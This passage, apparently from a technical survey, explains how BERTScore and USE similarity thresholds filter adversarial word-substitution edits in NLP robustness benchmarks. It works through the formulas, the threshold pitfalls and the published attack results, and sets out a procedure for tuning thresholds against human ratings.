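Starting from the original text x gives recall, and starting from the edited text x̂ gives precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, combines them:

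$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here n and m are the numbers of tokens in the original and edited texts, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of token i in the original and token j in the edited text. Word order affects the score only through the embeddings, because a token can match a token at any position in the other text.

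BERTScore's greedy matching allows several tokens to match the same token. MoverScore instead finds the way to turn one set of token vectors into the other with the least total movement. Zhang and colleagues tried this method with the same embeddings and found no consistent improvement over greedy matching.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack changes "best screen work" to "top film work", and each word is one token. The similarities in this table are invented:

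| Original token | top | film | work |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| screen | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| work | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

For recall, take the highest value in each row. "Best" matches "top", "screen" matches "film" and "work" matches "work":

$$R = \frac{0.82 + 0.70 + 0.94}{3} = 0.82$$

For precision, take the highest value in each column. "Film" is closer to the original "work" than to "screen", so "film" and "work" in the edited text share a partner:

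$$P = \frac{0.82 + 0.76 + 0.94}{3} = 0.84$$

The two combine to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.84 \times 0.82}{0.84 + 0.82} \approx 0.83$$

Precision and recall differ more when the edit changes the number of tokens. If the attack deletes "screen", that token still counts towards recall, but its best remaining match is "work" at 0.58. If the other two tokens match perfectly, recall falls to (1 + 0.58 + 1) / 3 = 0.86, while precision stays at 1. In practice, the deletion would also slightly shift the embeddings of the remaining words.

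An insertion has the opposite effect. If the attack puts "not" in front of "best screen work", every original token still has its perfect match, so recall stays at 1. The new token affects only precision, which falls to 3.5 / 4 = 0.875 if the token's closest match has a similarity of 0.5. A filter that uses recall alone is therefore poor at catching added words, including negations. Swapping the roles of the two texts also swaps precision and recall, but F1 stays the same.

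In an experiment on shortened texts, Zhang and colleagues found that recall correlated with human ratings of how much meaning survived at 0.64, compared with 0.36 for precision. Precision correlated better with ratings of grammar, at 0.47 compared with 0.29 for recall. Recall may not be the better filter for adversarial edits, however, because shortening mostly removes content, which recall measures directly, while an attack can also replace or add it.

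### Giving rare words more weight

A plain average counts "the" as much as "worst". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction based on inverse document frequency (idf), which gives more weight to tokens that occur in fewer texts. For a collection of M reference texts,

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}$$

With natural logarithms, a token in 900 of 1,000 references has an idf of 0.11, and a token in five of them has 5.3, about 50 times as much. Recall then becomes a weighted average. If "best", "screen" and "work" have idf values of 3, 5 and 2, recall in the worked example falls from 0.82 to

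$$\frac{3 \times 0.82 + 5 \times 0.70 + 2 \times 0.94}{3 + 5 + 2} = 0.784$$

Inverse document frequency (idf) weights help if the words that determine the answer are rare. But "not" is common, so it gets a low weight even though it can reverse a sentence's meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting helped slightly only some of the time, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

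The weights also depend on the collection, and the *BERTScore* documentation on PyPI warns that they become unreliable when there are few references. If a filter scores one pair at a time and uses only that pair's original as the collection, every original token occurs in every reference, so all the weights are zero and the weighted average is undefined.

### The choice of model and layer

A BERTScore value depends on the model that supplies the embeddings. These models process text in a stack of layers, each of which gives every token a new vector. Zhang and colleagues tested the layers of twelve models and, for each model, kept the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. The middle layers usually did better than the last ones. The default for English is layer 17 of 24 in RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. For the smaller BERT-base, it is layer 9 of 12.

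A later version of the documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, suggests DeBERTa models trained on natural language inference because their scores agree better with human ratings. A newer program, documented in modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, uses ModernBERT by default. A paper can report a score from either of these, or from the earlier defaults, simply as "BERTScore".

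Training on natural language inference seems sensible for a validity filter, because the task requires a model to tell whether a small change to a sentence affects what follows from it. Zhang and colleagues found that this training made RoBERTa-large much better at recognising paraphrases in adversarial pairs. But training on a related task does not always help, since extra training on a paraphrase dataset made a BERT model worse at recognising them.

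RoBERTa and BERT accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the BERTScore software cuts off the rest. If an attack edits a review only past that limit, the two shortened texts are identical and receive a perfect score. RoBERTa also creates extra tokens for repeated spaces, so the BERTScore documentation recommends removing the extra spaces before scoring.

Zhang and colleagues scored about 192 sentence pairs per second with BERTScore on a single graphics card. TextFooler made 1,134 queries for an average long review, and scoring that many candidates at the same speed would take about six seconds. Long reviews would take longer to score than the sentences Zhang's team tested.

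### Why raw scores crowd near the top

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but the contextual embeddings of unrelated tokens often have a high cosine. With RoBERTa models, good and bad matches therefore get very similar raw scores. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences for each language and model and took the average score as a baseline b. The rescaled score is

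$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

Precision and recall have corresponding formulas. A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

The BERTScore documentation on PyPI reports RoBERTa-large scores for the same example files with and without baseline rescaling. The raw F1 is 0.959, and the rescaled F1 is 0.759. Solving the rescaling formula for b gives a baseline of about 0.83, which is the typical raw score for two unrelated English sentences, so a raw threshold of 0.85 would reject very little.

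The baseline varies with the model and language. When Zhang and colleagues used multilingual BERT to score translations into German, one system had a raw F1 of 0.867 and a rescaled F1 of 0.656, which implies a baseline of about 0.615. The same raw score then means something quite different:

| Raw F1 | Rescaled, RoBERTa-large on English | Rescaled, multilingual BERT on German |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
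| 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A rescaled threshold of 0.90 with RoBERTa-large corresponds to a raw threshold of 0.983. Anyone who copies "BERTScore ≥ 0.90" from a paper without knowing whether the scores were rescaled could build a filter that is far too loose or too strict.

In Morris's experiments, BERTScore generally gave lower scores than USE, and Morris suggests that a USE threshold of 0.8 might correspond to a BERTScore threshold of 0.5. Almost any pair of English sentences would pass a threshold of 0.5 with raw scores from RoBERTa-large, so Morris must have used a different model or setting.

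Rescaling does not make the filter more accurate. It preserves the order of the scores, so every raw threshold has a rescaled one that accepts exactly the same edits.

The BERTScore software prints a code that records the model, the layer, the use of idf, the software versions and whether the scores are rescaled. With the default English settings, the code begins "roberta-large_L17_no-idf". The versions matter because a library update once changed how RoBERTa's tokenizer handled the first space in a text, which lowered BERTScore's agreement with human ratings. A benchmark report should include this code, the threshold and whether it applies to precision, recall or F1.

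### What the validation studies measured

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on machine translation. In one set of tests, they compared it with human ratings of 149 translation systems. When they averaged the scores for each system, the correlation between its F1 score and the human ratings was at least 0.988 for six of the seven languages translated into English. For Turkish, which had only five systems, the correlation was 0.499.

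Averaging hides errors on individual sentences, but a filter has to judge each edit individually. For single sentences, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For translations into English, the correlation for BERTScore's F1 was between 0.26 and 0.55. This is only moderate agreement, though better than the 0.15 to 0.42 for BLEU, a standard measure that counts shared word sequences. BERTScore also had difficulty with factual errors, such as a wrong weekday.

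The second test used twelve image captioning systems. Recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, and idf weights raised the correlation to 0.92. The correlation was only 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people mainly wanted a caption to mention the main objects in the picture. The best variant for one task can therefore be a poor choice for another.

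The third test is the closest to adversarial edits. It uses PAWS, a set of sentence pairs in which swapping words often changes the meaning, as when "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.685 on PAWS and 0.761 on QQP, a set of real question pairs from Quora. BERTScore did better on PAWS than most older measures, which fell almost to chance, but it still put nearly a third of the comparisons in the wrong order. A BERT classifier trained on such pairs reached 0.831.

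Morris compared BERTScore with USE on both datasets and added a third dataset, built to resemble the output of an attack. This third dataset contained 1,000 sentences, each with versions in which synonyms or antonyms replaced 10% to 50% of the words.

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| QQP, real question pairs | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, swapped words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Synonym and antonym replacements | 0.635 | 0.710 |

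These results suggest that BERTScore is a better filter than USE when two texts share most of their words. But USE did better when Morris used the two measures as constraints in actual attacks.

That experiment used two kinds of attack. One tried to fool a classifier with synonyms, and the other was Morris's antonym attack, which here had to replace at least three words. Both had to keep the similarity above the same threshold. A good constraint allows many synonym attacks to succeed before it allows many antonym attacks to. Morris repeated the attacks at different thresholds and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. USE scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and victim model. The gap was largest for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on an inference dataset (0.721 against 0.575) and smallest for BERT on film reviews (0.383 against 0.382).

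Morris suspects that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and USE at detecting larger ones. This would fit USE's better results in an experiment that required at least three antonyms. The range of thresholds could also have favoured USE, because BERTScore's scores were generally lower and Morris tested only thresholds of 0.75 and above on two of the three datasets. The range is unlikely to explain the whole result, since USE also did better on the third dataset, where the thresholds started at 0.5.

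A fixed set of pairs also cannot show how a filter performs under a search. Translation systems try to produce good translations, and nobody chose the PAWS pairs because BERTScore misjudged them. An attack tries many candidates and keeps one that passes the filter and fools the victim model. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 5% of invalid edits, and an attack tries 40 invalid edits of one text. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

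$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

A filter with a low error rate on a fixed test set can still fail often when an attack has many attempts, even though a real filter's errors are not independent.

### Hard thresholds and soft penalties

A threshold is a hard constraint: an edit that scores below it fails, however well it fools the victim model. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, contrast this with a soft constraint, which adds dissimilarity to the quantity that the attack minimises. Let ℓ be the adversarial loss, which is lower when the victim model is more wrong, and let ρ measure the difference between the texts. The two formulations are

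$$\text{hard:} \quad \min_{x'} \ \ell(x') \ \text{ subject to } \ \rho(x, x') \leq \epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{soft:} \quad \min_{x'} \ \ell(x') + \lambda \, \rho(x, x')$$

The weight λ determines how heavily the attack penalizes dissimilarity relative to the loss. For example, edit A might have a loss of 0 and a BERTScore recall R of 0.90, while edit B has a loss of 1.5 and a recall of 0.97. With ρ = 1 − R and λ = 20, the objective is 0 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 for A and 1.5 + 20 × 0.03 = 2.1 for B, so the attack selects A. With λ = 50, the objective is 5.0 for A and 3.0 for B, so it selects B. A hard recall threshold of 0.95 would reject A in both cases.

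Guo and colleagues needed a penalty because their attack, GBDA, relies on gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the loss. A yes-or-no test doesn't provide this information. To use gradients, GBDA replaces each word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and gives the models an average of the word embeddings weighted by those probabilities. It adjusts the probabilities to lower the sum of the adversarial loss, a fluency penalty from a language model, and λ(1 − R), where R is idf-weighted recall. It then samples up to 100 texts from the probabilities and stops when one fools the victim model.

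The attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG-News from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average USE cosine similarity of 0.82 between original and edited texts. When Guo and colleagues transferred attacks to other models, raising λ made the changes less aggressive, but the attack needed more queries to lower accuracy by the same amount.

No step in GBDA rejects a text for being too different from the original. Guo and colleagues point out that one could add hard constraints when sampling the texts, but they did not, and some of their examples clearly change the meaning. In a news item about Turkey's talks to join the European Union, the attack changed "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona". In an inference task, it changed a claim that pesticide levels had "no assigned value" to say they had a "varying assigned value". The original claim contradicted the other sentence, which mentioned official limits,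 but the edited one hardly does.

*TextGrad* (2022), which presents another gradient-based attack, notes that GBDA was the only method in its comparison without a hard limit on changes. All the others, including TextGrad, could change at most 25% of the words. The two approaches can be used together, with a penalty to guide the search towards similar texts and a threshold to reject the ones that are still too different.

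Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, use the same BERTScore penalty for an attack that rewrites whole sentences. A neural network compresses the original sentence into a vector, the attack adds random changes to the vector, and a second network turns the result back into text. The attack does not need the victim model's gradients. It tries 20 rewrites in each of up to 50 rounds and uses the victim model's probabilities and the penalty to decide which changes to the vector to favour.

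Moraffah and Liu tested penalty weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. As the weight rose, the edited texts became more similar to the originals and the attack success rate fell. Guo and colleagues had used weights between 20 and 200 for the same kind of penalty in GBDA. The two adversarial losses are on the same scale, but GBDA also requires the victim model to be wrong by a set margin, adds a fluency penalty and searches differently. The same weight can therefore have a different effect in each attack, and a penalty weight alone is an even weaker indication of validity than a threshold.

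Both attacks penalise only low recall. A rewritten sentence can contain new claims, but these lower recall only indirectly, by changing the embeddings of the other words. The problem is smaller for GBDA, which replaces tokens but never inserts them. A penalty based on F1 would count added words directly.

Moraffah and Liu measured similarity with USE to avoid favouring their attack by scoring it with the measure it had optimised. On AG-News, the attack succeeded against BERT 81.2% of the time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Many of these rewrites would fall below TextBugger's threshold of 0.8, but that alone does not make them invalid, since a good paraphrase can differ from the original in most of its words.

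### Measures in recent attacks

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) still measure similarity with USE in *LBA*, an attack for victim models that return only a label. They test it on models from BERT to GPT-4o. LBA starts with random synonym replacements that change the label, then looks for better versions. It scores each version with a weighted sum of USE cosine (0.25), reduction in the number of changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). The cosine is thus a soft criterion, and changing fewer words can make up for a lower similarity.

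The LBA search optimizes for a high USE cosine, and the study also uses this score to report how similar the final texts are to the originals. As an independent check, GPT-4o and ten volunteers labeled edited texts.

Older attacks are also still used to generate test data. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) tested their method for detecting adversarial texts on edits from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a character-level attack, most of which they generated with TextAttack. Their TextFooler examples come from an attack that still checks sentence meaning mainly with a threshold on USE similarity.

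## Choosing the similarity threshold

Filtering by similarity score requires choosing a threshold. Several attack papers and toolkits copied theirs from earlier work, but the same threshold can have quite a different effect in a new setting.

### Thresholds copied from earlier work

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of a word and its replacement. They chose this threshold by experiment to balance the variety of candidates against similarity in meaning. According to the notes in TextAttack's version of the attack, the real value is 0.5, judging by the released code and some test results.

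The genetic attack's minimum word cosine is 0.75 only if its limit of 0.5 applies to the squared distance, as in TextAttack's version. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the attack, give the limit as a Euclidean distance. Without the squaring, the minimum cosine would be

$$\cos(u, v) = 1 - \frac{0.5^2}{2} = 0.875$$

TextFooler's sentence threshold is also uncertain. TextAttack expresses it as an angular similarity, which depends on the angle θ between the two vectors, in radians:

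$$\text{angular similarity} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

According to TextAttack, TextFooler's programmers wanted a minimum of 0.5 on this scale but forgot to divide the angle by π. Their program therefore accepts an edit only if the angle is at most 0.5 radians. The same "0.5" can thus describe three very different filters:

| What the 0.5 refers to | Largest angle allowed | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|
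| Cosine similarity | 60° | 0.50 |
| Angular similarity | 90° | 0.00 |
| Angular similarity without the division by π | 29° | 0.88 |

TextAttack's version also skips the check for texts shorter than the 15-word window. The edited sentences in TextFooler's two inference datasets average only 8 and 11 words. If the original program skips short texts too, most of these sentences were never checked, which would help explain why their similarity to the originals averaged as little as 0.45. New attacks built with TextAttack's default USE setting have yet another threshold, an angular similarity of 0.8, equivalent to a cosine of 0.81.

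A threshold of 0.9 spread in a similar way. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods and required at least 0.9 for word cosine, BERTScore F1 and the angular similarity of USE vectors. It cited Morris and colleagues' finding that high thresholds favour similar meaning, but did not test 0.9 with readers. The three limits are not equally strict. An angular similarity of 0.9 is a cosine of 0.95, while a raw BERTScore of 0.9 with RoBERTa-large is 0.41 after rescaling.

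Yoo and colleagues combined these limits with three sources of candidates, including HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. The table gives the success rates of a greedy search against BERT. SNLI is one of the inference datasets.

| Source of candidates | Similarity limits, all 0.9 | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Word cosine and BERTScore | 39.5% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
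| WordNet | USE | 63.2% | 59.4% | 49.6% |
| HowNet | BERTScore | 93.2% | 78.6% | 87.3% |

Both the candidates and the limits differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of either, but it shows that a BERTScore limit of 0.9 can leave an attack almost unhindered.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, reused the 0.9 minimum for both word cosine and BERTScore. Most search methods succeeded about 20% of the time with these limits and almost 100% without them. Berger and colleagues attributed the low rate mainly to the word limit. At a minimum cosine of 0.9, words in the counter-fitted space have 0.72 neighbours on average, and those with any neighbours have 2.63, so only about 27% of words have a permitted replacement. With so few options, picking replacements at random until one flipped the label worked 17.3% of the time on short film reviews, close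 to the 17% to 22% for established search methods.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict for meaningful research on search methods. That objection is reasonable when comparing searches. In a benchmark, however, a low attack success rate could mean either that the constraints are too strict or that the model withstands valid edits, and the only way to distinguish these is to judge the edits themselves.

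### Tuning thresholds to readers' ratings

Morris and colleagues collected such judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw each original text beside its edited version, in random order and with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average rating of 4, which means that raters agreed overall. They avoided asking how similar the texts were, because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

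Ten workers rated each of 100 successful edits for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. The genetic attack's edits did worse, averaging 2.70, despite its stricter word limit. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefited from its check on sentence similarity, which the genetic attack lacks. The attacks also targeted different victim models, which may explain some of the gap.

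An edit that raters score low for preserving meaning can still leave the correct label unchanged. When Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label film reviews edited by the genetic attack, 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. A threshold tuned to meaning would probably reject many edits that keep the correct label, so a benchmark builder needs to decide whether a valid edit must preserve the meaning or only the label before collecting ratings.

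Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would raise the average to 4. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. After grouping the word pairs by cosine similarity, they chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With this minimum in place, they ran the attack at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 edits per threshold. The 5,000 ratings would cost $300 at the six cents they paid for each. They chose 0.98, where readers on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning.

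Morris and colleagues set the 0.98 sentence threshold for a BERT encoder trained to judge sentence similarity, which they used instead of USE. They tuned it only with the word-similarity threshold already at 0.9, so 0.98 may be too loose for an attack with a lower word-similarity threshold.

The stricter attack, which also includes a grammar checker, succeeded much less often than TextFooler on all five datasets. These include IMDB, which consists of long film reviews, and MNLI, the second inference dataset. Workers did not rate the edits to the inference datasets.

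| Dataset | Mean rating, TextFooler | Mean rating, stricter version | Success, TextFooler | Success, stricter version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

Even with the tuned thresholds, the Yelp edits fell just short of 4. The stricter limits also leave fewer test items. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful edits from 9,595 short film reviews, while the stricter version produced 825, or about one for every 12 reviews.

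In a random sample of ten short reviews, the new limits stopped the attack on eight that TextFooler had edited successfully. In one of the eight, TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which a good filter should reject. In another, it had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which barely changes the reviewer's verdict.

The second edit looks like a false reject, and the study did not measure how common these are. During the tuning of the sentence threshold, workers rated only edits that had passed it, so their ratings can reveal invalid edits that the filter accepted but not valid edits that it rejected. Berger and colleagues' complaint that the limits are too strict concerns these unmeasured false rejects.

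An average of 4 can also hide many bad edits. If three-quarters of the edits average 4.7 and the rest average 2, the overall mean is slightly above 4, although one edit in four changes the meaning.

### Looser constraints or better search?

To find out which limits mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the stricter attack again:

| Version of the stricter attack | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
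|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Removing the word threshold restored two to four times as many percentage points of success as removing the sentence threshold. On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold did slightly better than the original TextFooler, even though it still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. The neighbour counts from Berger and colleagues suggest why the word threshold matters more. At 0.9, it leaves most words with no replacement, so few edits reach the sentence check. Removing the sentence threshold still roughly tripled or quadrupled the success rate.

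Morris and colleagues also investigated why TextFooler had seemed stronger than the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but the two attacks differ in both their search methods and their constraints. Unlike TextFooler's greedy, word-by-word search, the genetic attack keeps a population of edited texts, combines the most promising ones and changes them further. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under both sets of constraints on short film reviews:

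| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77 queries per text) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
| Stricter | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, though it was far slower. TextFooler's apparent lead therefore came from its looser constraints, not from a better search. The ranking of the searches is much less clear than the effect of the constraints, because TextFooler's success rate on the same dataset is 86.6% in the paper's main results and 91.1% in this comparison. That difference is bigger than the one between the two searches.

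The choice of search method can matter more when the constraints permit more edits. In tests with HowNet candidates by Yoo and colleagues, the genetic search succeeded on 80.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 53.6%. With counter-fitted candidates and the added word limit, they succeeded on 21.8% and 17.0%. A higher success rate is evidence of a better search only if the attacks share the same constraints and source of candidates.

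### A procedure for a new benchmark

Someone building a new benchmark can measure both kinds of filter error directly:

1. Decide whether edits must preserve the label or the meaning. Fix the attack, the source of candidates, the similarity model and the size of any window.
2. Run the attack with a very low similarity threshold and draw a sample of edits from the whole range of scores.
3. Have readers judge each pair without seeing its score.
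4. Count the false accepts and false rejects at several thresholds.
5. Choose the threshold at which the errors cost least.
6. Run the attack again at that threshold and have readers judge a fresh sample.

The last step is necessary because the first sample was drawn with a very loose threshold, so it contains fewer of the misjudged edits that a filtered search finds.

Suppose readers judge 200 pairs and find 120 valid and 80 invalid. A loose threshold keeps 110 of the valid edits and 50 of the invalid ones, while a stricter one keeps 70 valid and 14 invalid.

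| | No filter | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid edits kept | 120 | 110 | 70 |
| False rejects | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| False accepts | 80 | 50 | 14 |
| Share of accepted edits that are valid | 60% | 69% | 83% |

The loose threshold raises the share of valid edits only from 60% to 69%. The strict one raises it to 83% but discards 50 of the 120 valid edits.

The choice depends on how much each error costs. If a false accept costs a and a false reject costs r, the total cost at a threshold is

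$$\text{cost} = a \times \text{false accepts} + r \times \text{false rejects}$$

If both errors have a weight of 1, the weighted total is 50 + 10 = 60 for the loose threshold and 14 + 50 = 64 for the strict one, so the loose one is slightly better. If a false accept has three times the weight of a false reject, the totals are 160 and 92, and the strict threshold is clearly better. With weights a for a false accept and r for a false reject, the totals are equal when 50a + 10r = 14a + 50r, or when a is about 1.1 times r.

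A false accept does serious harm in a benchmark published without human review, because it marks a correct answer as wrong. If people check every accepted edit, they lose only the time needed to read and discard the bad one. A false reject matters little when the builder can easily generate more edits, but it is a serious loss when original texts are scarce. False rejects also do more harm if the filter tends to reject one kind of valid edit, such as paraphrases, because the benchmark then no longer tests that kind.

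The calculation can also show that a filter is not good enough. Rejecting all 200 edits would produce no false accepts and 120 false rejects, for a total penalty of 120r. The strict threshold has a penalty of 14a + 50r, which is higher than 120r when a false accept is more than five times as bad as a false reject. In that case, the builder needs a better filter or a human check, unless an even stricter threshold does better than rejecting everything.

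The share of accepted edits that are valid depends on both the threshold and the proportion of valid edits the attack produces. Suppose the attack really produces 280 invalid edits for every 120 valid ones. If the error rates stay the same, the strict threshold keeps 70 valid and 49 invalid edits, so only 59% of the accepted edits are valid. A builder who oversamples one part of the score range has to correct for the oversampling before estimating this share.

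Small samples make the error rates uncertain. In the example, the strict threshold accepts 14 of 80 invalid edits, or 17.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 27%. With 200 pairs, a builder can distinguish a loose threshold from a strict one, but probably not 0.97 from 0.98. Testing many thresholds on one sample also favours one that did well by luck, which is another reason to judge a fresh sample at the end.

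Morris's comparison of synonym and antonym attacks offers a rough substitute for readers' labels by counting every synonym edit as valid and every antonym edit as invalid. The first assumption is doubtful because the synonyms came from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee found that such swaps often use the wrong sense of a word. The method can help narrow the range of thresholds before readers judge any pairs, but it cannot replace their judgments.

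### Thresholds that vary by word

A fixed threshold treats every word alike, although some words have many close replacements and others have none. Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator*, present SSCAE, an attack that computes a new threshold for each word it tries to replace. It gets candidates from BERT, scores each one with USE and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The version that worked best sets the threshold T at

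$$T = S_N - \lambda \, (S_1 - S_N)$$

Here S₁ is the highest score, S_N is the Nth highest, and λ controls how far below S_N the threshold T lies. A candidate must score above both T and a fixed minimum of 0.7. SSCAE uses the same kind of rule for fluency, with scores from GPT-2.

As an example with invented scores, let N = 4 and λ = 1. If the four best candidates for one word score 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, then T = 0.93 − 0.03 = 0.90. If the four best for another word score 0.84, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, then T = 0.76 − 0.08 = 0.68, so the minimum of 0.7 applies instead. A candidate that scores 0.89 fails for the first word, while one that scores 0.75 passes for the second. Because the threshold adapts to the available candidates, it can accept invalid ones, since even the best may be invalid.

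Rafiei Asl and colleagues compared this rule with a constant threshold in attacks on BERT:

| Dataset | Threshold | Accuracy after the attack | Mean USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Constant | 2.2% | 0.87 |
| Yelp | Varies by word | 1.6% | 0.92 |
| MNLI | Constant | 11.2% | 0.78 |
| MNLI | Varies by word | 9.6% | 0.82 |

The varying threshold made the attack slightly stronger and raised the similarity of the edited texts. But USE both selected the candidates and measured the result, so the higher similarity is not independent evidence that the edits are valid. On Yelp, the USE check hardly limited the attack. When Rafiei Asl and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell only from 1.6% to 1.2%.

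In a positive Yelp review, SSCAE changed "Great location!" to "Terrible location!", which the paper presents as an edit that preserves the meaning. In a separate test, three doctoral students in applied linguistics labeled original and edited texts. The majority label was correct for 92.5% of the original Yelp reviews and 86.0% of those edited by SSCAE, compared with 91.2% and 77.4% on MNLI. SSCAE did slightly better than the three other attacks in the test, but the students did not compare constant and varying thresholds.

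Varying the threshold makes more sense when it corrects for something that affects the score but not an edit's validity, such as text length. A benchmark builder could split the judged pairs into short and long texts and choose a threshold for each group, provided both groups have enough pairs to estimate the errors.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

The same similarity score can mean different things in different datasets. The table gives figures for TextFooler's attacks on BERT. The first three columns of numbers come from Jin and colleagues, and the readers' ratings come from Morris and colleagues, who ran the attack separately.

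| Dataset | Average words per text | Words changed | Mean USE similarity | Mean rating for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 16.7% | 0.65 | 3.37 |
| Yelp | 152 | 13.9% | 0.74 | 3.05 |
| IMDB | 215 | 6.1% | 0.86 | 3.41 |

Edited IMDB reviews had much higher USE scores than edited short film reviews, but readers rated the two almost equally. Edited Yelp reviews also had higher USE scores than the short film reviews, but readers rated them lower. A USE threshold of 0.7 applied to finished texts would accept the average Yelp edit and reject the average short-review edit, even though readers rated the short-review edits higher.

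The USE similarity score falls as the share of words changed rises. On AG-News, where TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words, the mean similarity was only 0.57. Changing a small share of the words in a long review keeps the score high, but those words may be the ones that express the opinion.

A threshold is also specific to one encoder, because different similarity models' scores fall in different ranges. The choice of encoder affects the result even when the threshold adapts to the scores. When Rafiei Asl and colleagues replaced USE with Sentence-BERT, another sentence encoder, BERT's accuracy on IMDB after the attack rose from 4.2% to 8.7%. The builder can change encoders without collecting new judgments by scoring the same judged pairs with the new encoder and counting the errors again.

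The victim model matters too, because an attack has to make more changes to fool a more robust model. On AG-News, TextFooler changed 15.2% of the words to fool a convolutional network, 18.6% to fool a recurrent network and 22.0% to fool BERT, with mean similarities of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.57 respectively. A builder who tuned the threshold on attacks against a weak model should therefore expect heavier edits when targeting a stronger one, and should have readers judge a new sample from those attacks.

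## Constraints that depend on the task

A valid edit leaves alone whatever decides the correct answer, and that differs from task to task. Take the invented sentence "Their superb second album came out in 1990". Three one-word edits affect three tasks differently:

| Edit | Is the sentence positive? | Does it follow that the album is from 1990? | Is the sentence grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb → dreadful | Answer changes | Same answer | Same answer |
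| 1990 → 1991 | Same answer | Answer changes | Same answer |
| came → come | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |

A sentence encoder gives an edit the same score whatever the task. If an edit that changes a year to "1991" scores above the threshold, the filter wrongly accepts it for fact checking, but if it scores below, the filter wrongly rejects it for sentiment analysis. A benchmark with several tasks therefore needs rules for each task as well as a general similarity score.

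### Sentiment

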